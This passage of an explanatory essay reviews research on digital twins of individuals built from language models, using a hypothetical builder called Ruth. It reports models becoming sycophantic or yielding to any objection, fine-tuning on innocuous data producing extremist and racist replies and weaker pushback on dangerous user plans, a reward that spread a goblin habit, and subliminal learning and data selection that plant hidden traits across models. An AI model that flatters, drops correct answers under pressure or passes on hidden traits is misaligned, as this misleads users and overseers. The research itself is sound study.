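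The twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, a well-known irrationality that the human participants did show. In this effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two makes people choose the better option of that pair more often. Peng and colleagues also count the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, among the twins' failures, but their detailed results show that the humans didn't exhibit it either.

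The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected. In a newer task about green energy plans, only the people showed the effect. In a classic task about organ donation, only the twins did, and strongly. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the base model was probably trained on text about the organ donation study and reproduced its published result. Similarly, a reminder to think about accuracy before sharing news had no reliable effect on the people but made the twins more careful, as earlier papers would have predicted.

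So a twin can have a bias that its person lacks, or fail to show one that its person has. If a twin of Ruth were swayed by defaults, that alone wouldn't mean it got the habit from her.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran a wider check on 16 bias effects that the same panel of people had shown in earlier experiments. They prompted six models with the participants' data. The weakest reproduced 5 of the effects and the strongest, DeepSeek V4-Flash, 11. Several of the misses were large:

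- People's estimates of how many African countries there are normally drift towards any number they have just seen. Twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases.
- Typically about 45% of people refuse a vaccine in a scenario that tests whether they prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. In the five models with reported rates, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.
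- In a guessing game where the best strategy is always to pick the likelier outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of people.

These are group results, so reproducing an effect doesn't mean that the right individuals showed it. The tasks are also famous, which may have helped the models. Still, the gap between 5 and 11 suggests that the tendency towards rationality depends a good deal on the base model, so choosing a different one might produce a noticeably more fallible twin.

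### People at the extremes

If smoothing happens, it should be worst for people far from average. Zhang and Ma found a pattern that looks like this in every task they examined. When they plotted the twins' errors against the people's answers, the slope was negative. The higher a person's answer was, the further the twin's answer fell below it, and when a person's answer was low, the twin's was too high.

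This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the error is the twin's answer minus the person's, then

slope = r × (spread of twins ÷ spread of people) − 1

where r is the correlation between them. Suppose r is 0.2 and the twins vary exactly as much as people do. The slope is −0.8, although nothing has squeezed the answers together. Any twin that predicts poorly will overrate low scorers and underrate high ones, whatever the cause. A more telling result came from Zhang and Ma's personality tests, where the slopes moved closer to zero once the prompt included other answers related to the trait. A smaller set of highly relevant answers worked almost as well as everything the researchers had. That is what one would expect if w depends on the number of relevant examples and not on the total amount of data.

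Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, came closer to the case of a personal corpus because they used people's own writing. They prompted four models with the Facebook posts of 125 users, typically about 870 words per user, and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the users into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter on each trait, and also ran the models without any posts.

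When GPT-4 estimated users' openness, roughly a taste for new ideas and experiences, from their posts, its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. The error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, which was worse than the random draws. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated nearly everyone as very open would produce this pattern. Without any posts, GPT-4's average error was 0.58, so most of its improvement over random draws didn't come from the users' writing.

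The posts helped only in rare cases. They cut Llama 3.1's error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, and GPT-4 remained fairly accurate about disagreeable people too. Longer texts didn't reliably reduce the error.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models the user's real trait scores instead of the user's writing. Only GPT-4 used the scores well at both high and low extremes, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). The other models' answers often drifted back towards the average. Failing to detect a trait is therefore only part of the problem, because a model can be told that someone is unusually anxious and still answer like an average person. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

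Better data can also make a large difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann built prompted twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for four decades, and tested them on 183 questions they held back. Their best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure Peng and colleagues found, and their best accuracy was 78.8%. The twins improved as the prompt included more past answers, and did better with raw answers than with a written summary of the person.

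The most likely explanation is that the test questions came from the same survey as the personal data, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. They also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data and up to 650 people's real responses to each question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what looks like the base model overriding the person may therefore be due to missing information, since 500 answers about personality and money may not reveal how someone feels about hiring algorithms. Ruth's emails give a model a better chance of copying her, at least for the tax mistake, because they contain the very question she gets wrong.

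### Why prompted twins may mislead

The main weakness in this case for smoothing is that nearly all the twins were prompted. Their base models still had all their knowledge and trained courtesy in their weights, and were only instructed to act as if they didn't. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) tested whether models can play someone who is bad at mathematics. According to Ye and colleagues, it found that models can't play people who perform worse than they do. Fine-tuning is different in principle because it changes what the model writes when nobody asks it to pretend.

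Peng and colleagues tried one fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the whole panel's pooled answers. No set-up they tried, including this one, got above a correlation of 0.232. Pooled training can teach a model how people tend to answer, and perhaps how to make better use of a profile, but it doesn't make one person's habits the model's default. The larger fine-tuning projects have the same limitation. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a project that used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. Its main test was whether the model matched the distribution of answers across a group, which a model could do while being wrong about every individual.

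Training on one person doesn't guarantee a personal result either. When Ye and colleagues first made a steering vector for each of their participants, the part that differed between people made up 0.4% of the vectors' squared length. They had to retrain the vectors to make them mostly personal. A few pages of speech contain far more about how people talk in general than about how one person talks, so training that isn't designed to separate the two may learn mainly the general patterns. The models of individual chess players did learn personal mistakes, but they started from a base model that already made human blunders.

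### Simulated students

Education researchers have compared prompting with fine-tuning for simulating students' mistakes, because a simulated student is useful for training teachers only if it gets things wrong the way a real student would. To study what happens after a teacher objects, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, prompted seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. For example, a student might work out 82 − 25 as 63 by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. The teacher then explained the real mistake, explained a mistake the student hadn't made, or just said that the answer was wrong. A real student should mostly need the explanation of the real mistake.

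The models hardly distinguished between the right and wrong explanations. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after the right explanation, 94% after the wrong one and 93% after no explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 73%, 68% and 59% of the time. The better a model was at solving the problem, the less it behaved like a student. The prompt didn't name the misconception, which made the task harder. But some models that could describe the faulty reasoning convincingly when asked still dropped it at the first objection. If a client told a prompted twin of Ruth that £96 looked wrong, it would probably apologise and say £100, whatever Ruth would have done.

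Fine-tuning changed this considerably. Do and colleagues used LoRA to train two of the smaller models on invented conversations in which the student gives way only to the right explanation. They scored each model by taking how often it switched answers after the helpful reply and subtracting the average rate for the two unhelpful ones. A score of 0 means the model didn't distinguish helpful replies from unhelpful ones, and 1 means it did so perfectly. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on arithmetic and by 0.25 on a set of real exam questions. Training can therefore change how strongly a model is pulled back to the correct answer. But the training data showed students holding on to their mistakes under pressure, and Ruth's emails would show her doing the same only if clients had challenged her prices and she had defended them.

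Imitating real students is a harder test. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online conversations between maths tutors and middle school students to test how well models could write the student's next message. It compared prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini with two small Llama models fine-tuned on the students' messages.

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
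| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of message as the student (a question, an answer and so on) | 50–58% | 66–68% |
| Similarity of wording and meaning (maximum 1) | 0.55–0.60 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Same error, when the student made one | 1–3% | 5–8% |

Fine-tuning made the model sound much more like the student, but the model still failed to reproduce more than nine in ten of the student's errors. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic patterns of error. Even when Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation that included the student's mistakes, it matched those mistakes only 19% of the time.

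Despite these figures, the fine-tuned models were right and wrong in proportions much closer to the real students' than the prompted models were, so training had largely overridden the base model's competence. But they mostly didn't make the same mistake as the student. Some of these mistakes were slips that no model could have predicted, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. The models were also trained on all the students together, and they wrote in much the same way whether the real student was terse, talkative or close to giving up. The dataset had no earlier conversations by the same student, so the models couldn't learn that one child always adds the denominators. Ruth's sent mail would give a model that kind of history, though only a dozen of the emails involve the tax mistake.

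## The view that fine-tuning exaggerates a person into a type

Smoothing towards a moderate base model can't explain why some prompted twins were more extreme than the people they imitated, as when they overstated liberals' support for regulation. Supporters of the exaggeration view explain this by what the base model learned from the writing of millions of people. They argue that training it on Ruth's emails moves it towards the kind of person who writes such emails, so it answers as that kind of person would, even on subjects Ruth never wrote about. If blunt builders on the internet often sneer at their clients, her model may write sneering replies too, although she never did.

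*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) puts this idea in general terms. For a training example with request x and reply y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the example makes the model more like that character. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and why one trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states. It also fits the finding that training on insecure code has no such broad effect if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, since a decent programmer might supply it.

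The type a model infers can also be an improvement on its earlier behaviour. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model to answer truthfully on some topics made it more truthful on others, even when the training data contained no facts that could help. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their own account explains.

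### How weak hints could add up

Bayes' rule shows how a model could arrive at a type that no single email reveals. Suppose the base model can write as several types of person. After a corpus D, the probability of type t is

P(t | D) ∝ P(t) × P(email 1 | t) × P(email 2 | t) × …

and the model answers a new question with the mixture

P(answer | D) = Σ P(t | D) × P(answer | t)

In a simple case there are only two types, a courteous builder with a starting probability of 90% and a gruff one with 10%. Each of Ruth's emails is slightly terse, and the gruff builder is 1.1 times as likely as the courteous one to write such an email. One email barely changes the probabilities, but after 50 the odds in favour of the gruff builder are 1.1⁵⁰ ÷ 9, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the gruff type threatens late payers in 30% of replies and the courteous type never does, the model will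 threaten them in 28%, even if Ruth has never threatened anyone.

Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and 50 emails by one writer aren't 50 independent clues. The result is consistent with the proof that an exact copy of Ruth has the lowest loss, because the loss covers only the requests in her corpus. Two models could predict her emails about invoices equally well and still disagree completely about immigration, and nothing in the training data would favour the one that agrees with Ruth. Exaggeration should therefore be most common on subjects she rarely or never wrote about.

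### Two hundred answers about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested whether mild answers on one subject change a model's answers on others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions with answers written by a stronger language model. One set had 200 economics questions, answered in dry academic prose that was right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced. Other sets covered musical taste, food safety, workplace policy and practical finance. Apart from one deliberately false food-safety set, the answers were factually defensible and passed moderation.

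Graham and colleagues then asked each model about subjects missing from its training data and had a language model rate the political lean of the answers. They measured the shift on each question as the tuned model's average rating minus the base model's. Models trained on right-leaning economics moved right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and those trained on left-leaning economics moved left. Answers about holidays and food also moved a little, but answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved.

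The average shift was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left on the judge's scale. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, produced a leftward shift of 0.15. Sixty-two practical finance questions had about three quarters of the effect of the academic ones. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge showed the same pattern, so political bias in the judge alone doesn't explain it. Gemma-3, a smaller open model trained with LoRA, shifted much less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

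To look for extreme views, Graham and colleagues used two sets of 85 prompts, many of which pushed the model towards extreme right-wing or left-wing answers. A judge scored the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The researchers also asked eight open questions about the model's views on groups and issues, such as immigrants and gay marriage, and counted the replies with extreme content.

| Training data | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Open questions |
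| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the base model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Music, conservative fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music, progressive fan | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Food safety, accurate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Food safety, false | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

Some of the fine-tuned models made claims about racial inferiority, and others approved of political violence. The conservative music fan's data consisted of a hundred answers praising country music and the like, and none of them expressed such views.

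The balanced economics model is the most important comparison, because it shows what fine-tuning does without a deliberate slant. Like the right-leaning model, it moved to the right of the base model, and the two scored exactly the same on the right-wing prompts. Graham and colleagues think that even balanced economics implies somewhat right-wing views by the standards of GPT-4.1. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on almost anything weakens a chatbot's training to avoid extreme answers. That would also explain why the right-leaning model became more extreme on the left-wing prompts, which is surprising for a model trained on conservative economics. On the open questions, however, the balanced model gave no extreme replies and the right-leaning one gave 28%, so the slant clearly mattered there, although eight questions are too few for a precise figure.

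It is also unclear whether the models took on a type of person or just a set of associated ideas. A model trained on the opinions of a classical music snob gave conservative answers about gender but left-leaning ones about the environment, which sounds more like a particular professor than a party platform. Graham and colleagues write in workshop slides that they don't know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas. But the right-leaning models' answers also favored turning right at a fork and stirring clockwise. Conservatives aren't known for these preferences, so some of the spread probably comes from associations between words.

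### Tone without the content

One food-safety dataset comes close to giving a model a fault that the writer doesn't have. Its answers were factually correct but sounded like a polished wellness magazine. Graham and colleagues tested the resulting model on 40 messages from imaginary users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping insulin, and scored how firmly it objected, from 0 to 1. The base model scored 0.74 and the tuned model 0.58. Ruth could likewise be careful about building safety but write in the breezy manner of people who aren't. The tuned model also scored as more credulous on neutral questions, so the judge may have counted some of the tone as credulity.

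When Graham and colleagues rewrote the answers in the usual ChatGPT style without changing the content, the political shifts were generally smaller. Extreme replies to the open questions fell from 28% to 2% for right-leaning economics, though they rose from 7% to 12% for the classical music snob. One explanation is that answers in a chatbot's own style are weaker evidence of a new persona. Personal emails rarely sound like ChatGPT, so they may cause larger shifts than a company's edited training data.

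Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting, by putting five randomly chosen training examples into the base model's prompt. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had. On other subjects, the prompted model mostly moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned one but less far, and with the right-leaning examples it often barely moved. Studies of prompted twins may therefore underestimate how much a fine-tuned model exaggerates.

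They call the gap between the two methods amplification. These answers had no real writer with views on criminal justice, so the gap can't show that a model was more extreme than its writer, as a transfer ratio above 1 would. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compares prompted models with groups of real people, using political posts from Twitter. Some partisan hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common in the models' posts as in people's, and DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. The models overused hashtags and emojis most when the prompt included examples, so prompting can also exaggerate, at least in style.

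### What predicts how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on answers that were either unsafe or excessively flattering, all on one subject such as medicine. They then measured how often each model behaved that way on the training subject and on others. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line

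Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the line gives these rates:

| Rate on the training subject | Rate on the other subject |
| --- | --- |
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

The line was similar across the five models. Changing the learning rate, the LoRA rank or the length of training mostly moved a model along it, so a builder who used these settings to reduce the spread would also weaken the trait where it was wanted. For unsafe answers, training only the last few layers did better. In the test of spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when only the last three.

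Models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the one they had learned from, whichever layers were trained. If Ruth praises every client's taste in kitchens, her model may also praise a client's plan to remove a load-bearing wall.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how habits spread between contexts instead of between subjects. They trained 120 models, each under one of 15 standing instructions, to pick up one of four habits, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins. Habits spread more widely when the instruction was closer to the model's default persona, as with "You are a helpful assistant". The correlation between an instruction's distance from that persona and how contained the habit stayed was 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other.

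They also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond to a playful instruction as it would by default, then teaching it flattery under that instruction. The gap in flattery between the training context and other contexts fell from 26 percentage points to under 6. A builder who trains under the instruction "You are Ruth" is therefore less likely to change how the model behaves when it plays anyone else. But people who talk to Ruth's twin always meet it in her persona, and the instruction doesn't stop a habit from spreading from one topic to another within that persona.

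### OpenAI's goblins

Zhao and colleagues chose goblins because of a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy's responses as in the rest.

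The cause was the reward OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring system gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied it only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but goblin mentions increased in nearly the same proportion without that instruction. Some of the model's outputs also became training data for later models, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also had the habit.

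This was a harmless quirk that came from a reward, whereas a personal model usually learns from examples of someone's writing. But a similar loop could form if a griefbot company regularly retrained a model on the model's own conversations. The model might then constantly use a phrase that the dead man used occasionally.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

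1. The researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
4. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

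Researchers disagree about the mechanism. On one account, the instruction about cats shifts the teacher's internal state, which also slightly changes the numbers it tends to produce. An identical model can match those numbers most easily by making the same shift, which also produces the preference for cats. A different base model has different links between numbers and animals. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model prompted to favor cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while a student from the Llama family did so in only a few percent.

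Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on a particular training method. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at very low or very high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. It was also fragile. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when given the instruction it had seen in training, but only 13% of the time with no instruction, close to the untrained model's 9%.

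Feng and colleagues showed that the dependence on middling ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank separately, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. With about 26,000 lists, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly. So subliminal learning isn't an artefact of LoRA, although low-rank LoRA needs the least data for it.

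Students often pick up something less specific than the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own, often a related one, such as green when the teacher preferred emerald. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, students did mostly pick up whether the teacher loved or hated it.

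### Human writing and AI drafts

Subliminal learning through number lists works well only when teacher and student share a base model. Ruth is a person and shares no base model with Qwen, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn her private dislikes from the figures in her invoices.

Human writing can still carry a hidden trait if someone selects it for that purpose. Feng and colleagues used a method called logit-linear selection on existing collections of questions, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. For a question p and an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", each pair receives the score

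w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

A high score means that the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. The researchers started with 1.55 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, removed those that mentioned owls, and kept about 37,000 with the highest scores. A model trained on these pairs wrote about owls more often. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that data selected this way can also make models more flattering, including models unrelated to the one used to select the data.

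Nobody would deliberately choose Ruth's emails this way, but someone preparing the training data might ask a language model to pick the ones that sound most like her. The model could favour emails that fit the stereotype of a gruff builder. With only a few thousand emails to choose from, any hidden effect would probably be much smaller than with a million pairs. The more obvious risk is that the selection would leave out her gentler messages.

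A corpus that an AI system helped to write is more exposed. Suppose an email assistant drafted a third of Ruth's messages. Her personal model will learn the assistant's phrases and manners as if they were hers, even without any subliminal effect. It could also pick up a hidden trait that the assistant has and the personal model's base lacks, for example because the assistant's maker gave it a special personality. The effect would be strongest if both used the same base model. But in a related experiment, teacher models with a hidden preference answered ordinary requests, and that preference can spread to other model families because the answers keep faint traces of it in their wording. When Feng and colleagues mixed such answers with clean ones, the effect weakened, and it disappeared once the share of answers from those teachers was small enough.

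*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to penalise the student for departing from its base model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. In the number experiments, this cut the average rise in the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on changes to the weights had the opposite effect, so the kind of penalty seems to matter. In a personal model, penalising departures from the base might also suppress the habits that the builder wants to keep.

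### A real corpus contradicts itself

The main weakness of the case for exaggeration is that the training data in these experiments usually leaned one way, as with the 200 economics answers that were all right-leaning. Ruth, by contrast, is terse with suppliers but patient with apprentices, and she complains about taxes in one email and about underfunded schools in the next. In the example with two types of builder, 50 terse emails made the gruff type almost certain, but 50 equally strong signs of courtesy would bring its probability back to 10%.

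Graham and colleagues tested something similar by mixing their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant replies. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned left in all ten political categories. The right-leaning model differed clearly from the base in only two of the ten. Mixing in other data therefore reduces the shift, but unreliably, and neutral replies aren't the same as the writing of a person who disagrees with herself. Liu and colleagues' work on algebra mistakes is more encouraging, since mixing in correct solutions kept a mistake from spreading.

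A corpus can also be varied overall but one-sided on one subject. Ruth's emails may show every mood towards clients and suppliers, while nearly all her replies to women who apply for site work steer them to the office. Her kindness to apprentices does little to contradict that pattern. If fine-tuning exaggerates any of her traits, it may well be this prejudice, which could then appear in advice she never gave about childcare or politics.

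## Whether a convincing voice shows that opinions and habits came with it

If a model of Ruth signs off with "Onwards" and grumbles about suppliers the way she does, her friends may assume that it also shares her views and failings. They would mostly be right if the copying view is correct. If the smoothing view is correct, the voice is weak evidence of either. If the exaggeration view is correct, they could come to think Ruth's opinions are harsher than they are.

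Several research groups have tested how well a model can pass for a particular person. None scored flaws, but some of their results are relevant to opinions and habits. The judges ranged from strangers to old friends, and how well they knew the person made a large difference to the results.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

In an early test, reported in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who supplied the texts. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded model answers that were too short and two others, but never picked out the best ones. Judges then saw all five answers to a question and chose the one they thought was Dennett's.

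| Judges | Number | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Graduates, most of whom had never heard of him | 98 | 24% |

Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach at least 80%. If an expert recognises Dennett's answer on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + 0.2(1 − k), which equals 0.51 when k is about 0.39.

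Some of that recognition had little to do with philosophy. The experts did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, answering 80% and 76% correctly. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used surnames or pronouns, presumably because Dennett's published work does. Fine-tuning on a person's books can't teach a model habits that the person shows only in private.

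On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer, while eleven picked one of the model's, which said that some existing robots probably have beliefs already. The model's answer therefore matched the experts' idea of Dennett better than his own did. His reply seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence, since he does regard chess computers as very limited agents.

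The model also produced opinions that Dennett doesn't hold. One answer was that chimpanzees are very unlikely to be able to suffer, and that mistreating an animal is like mistreating a stone. The experts rated it 1.2 out of 5 for likeness to Dennett, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues agree that it badly misrepresents him. Another was a contemptuous remark that most people have almost no appetite for risk or novelty. These answers might reflect a type of philosopher that the model had inferred, or just GPT-3's unreliability. We can't tell which, because the researchers didn't put the questions to GPT-3 without the fine-tuning. Either way, a student who knew Dennett only through the model could think he was callous about animals.

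One answer described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as due to appear next year, though it came out in 2003. Dennett probably wrote something similar at the time, so the model may have accurately copied a statement that was no longer true of him in 2022. A corpus that covers decades can also contain mistakes and prejudices that the person has since given up.

The model also seemed to exaggerate Dennett's style slightly. In its 3,240 words, the researchers found 124 different five-word strings that also occur in Dennett's works, or 38 per thousand words. Dennett's own answers had 18 in 745 words, or 24 per thousand. Most of the model's longer matches were stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as". The researchers suggest that the model might be a "supernormal" Dennett that uses his favourite phrases more than he does. However, the sample of his own answers is small, and a transfer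 ratio can't be calculated without a figure for the base model.

### Imitating novelists

Later models imitate style much better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI and human imitations of well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote the human imitations and also served as expert readers of one another's work. In each test of style, a reader saw a passage by the real author, one human imitation and one AI imitation, and chose the closer imitation.

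The researchers first prompted three chatbots with 20 excerpts by an author and a description of that author's style. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Among expert readers, the odds ratio for stylistic fidelity rose from 0.16 with prompting to 8.16 with fine-tuning. A value above 1 means readers favoured the AI.

These numbers make the change look larger than it is. The study divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human, so if readers choose the AI in a share p of comparisons,

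odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI 74% of the time, and 0.16 means about 29%, which is still a clear reversal. A larger group of general readers went from no preference to choosing the AI about 80% of the time. But the AI was compared with a skilled human imitator, so the result doesn't show that the models could pass for the authors.

Fine-tuning removed some of the base model's bad habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a text's detector score and the experts' dislike of it before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. The size of the corpus made little difference, and two books were enough to imitate Tony Tulathimutte. This is good evidence against stylistic smoothing.

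The models also acquired individual authors' traits. The one trained on Tulathimutte wrote in his bawdy, profane style, which chatbots usually avoid. The one trained on Junot Díaz mixed Spanish and English and used Spanish slang and insults for comic effect, whereas a prompted model had written flowery prose full of clichés.

Mixing languages is a quirk, and so is swearing in a novel. Swearing could become a flaw if the same model answered letters from bereaved readers. The insults are harder to classify, because in fiction they belong to a narrator or a character. A novelist can write a contemptuous narrator without feeling contempt, but the training data doesn't mark which sentences express the author's own views. A model could therefore copy the cruelty in someone's books perfectly and still misrepresent the person. Private emails have less of this problem, although Ruth might quote a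 rude client or be sarcastic.

The experiment didn't test whether the models shared the authors' opinions. Each request contained a detailed summary of what the original passage said, so the model had to supply only the wording. The experiment also couldn't have revealed many inherited errors. Fine-tuned models sometimes write ungrammatical or inconsistent text, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o correct grammar, typos, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged the excerpts. If a model had picked up an author's muddled reasoning, this step might have removed it.

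Readers weren't looking for the writer's opinions or habits. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that judges gave in a closely related experiment. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives.

### Ten years of one person's messages

Someone who has known a person for years can notice when an imitation gets that person's opinions wrong, as well as their tone. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) used such people as judges. A volunteer provided about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all, and the researchers used them to build five imitations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One used only a LoRA adapter trained on the messages. Two left the base model unchanged and gave it relevant past messages, through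 either ordinary retrieval or a more elaborate memory system. The other two combined the adapter with retrieval or with memory.

The volunteer and all five imitations answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

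One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities because "you get to meet all kinds of people".

| Imitation | Choice | How the answer put it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter only | None | Called it a tough question, saw appeal in both and asked "What about you?" |
| Retrieval only | Leaned towards big cities | Envied the opportunities but brought up the competition, with two questions back |
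| Memory only | Leaned towards big cities | Added a wish for small-town quiet now and then |
| Adapter and retrieval | Big cities | "Probably the opportunities", with one short reason |
| Adapter and memory | Big cities | Small cities are too slow, and "I can't really live like that" |

The adapter alone produced a casual reply with no opinion in it. The two systems without an adapter favored the volunteer's view but hedged, as chatbots often do. The adapter with memory gave a blunt answer, perhaps blunter than that of the volunteer, who had given a reason for liking big cities but hadn't complained about small ones. The judges still ranked this answer the most plausible of the five machine answers.

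Over all 60 questions, too, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. The friends ranked the adapter alone above retrieval alone 61% of the time. They ranked the two combined above retrieval alone 69% of the time and above the adapter alone 61% of the time.

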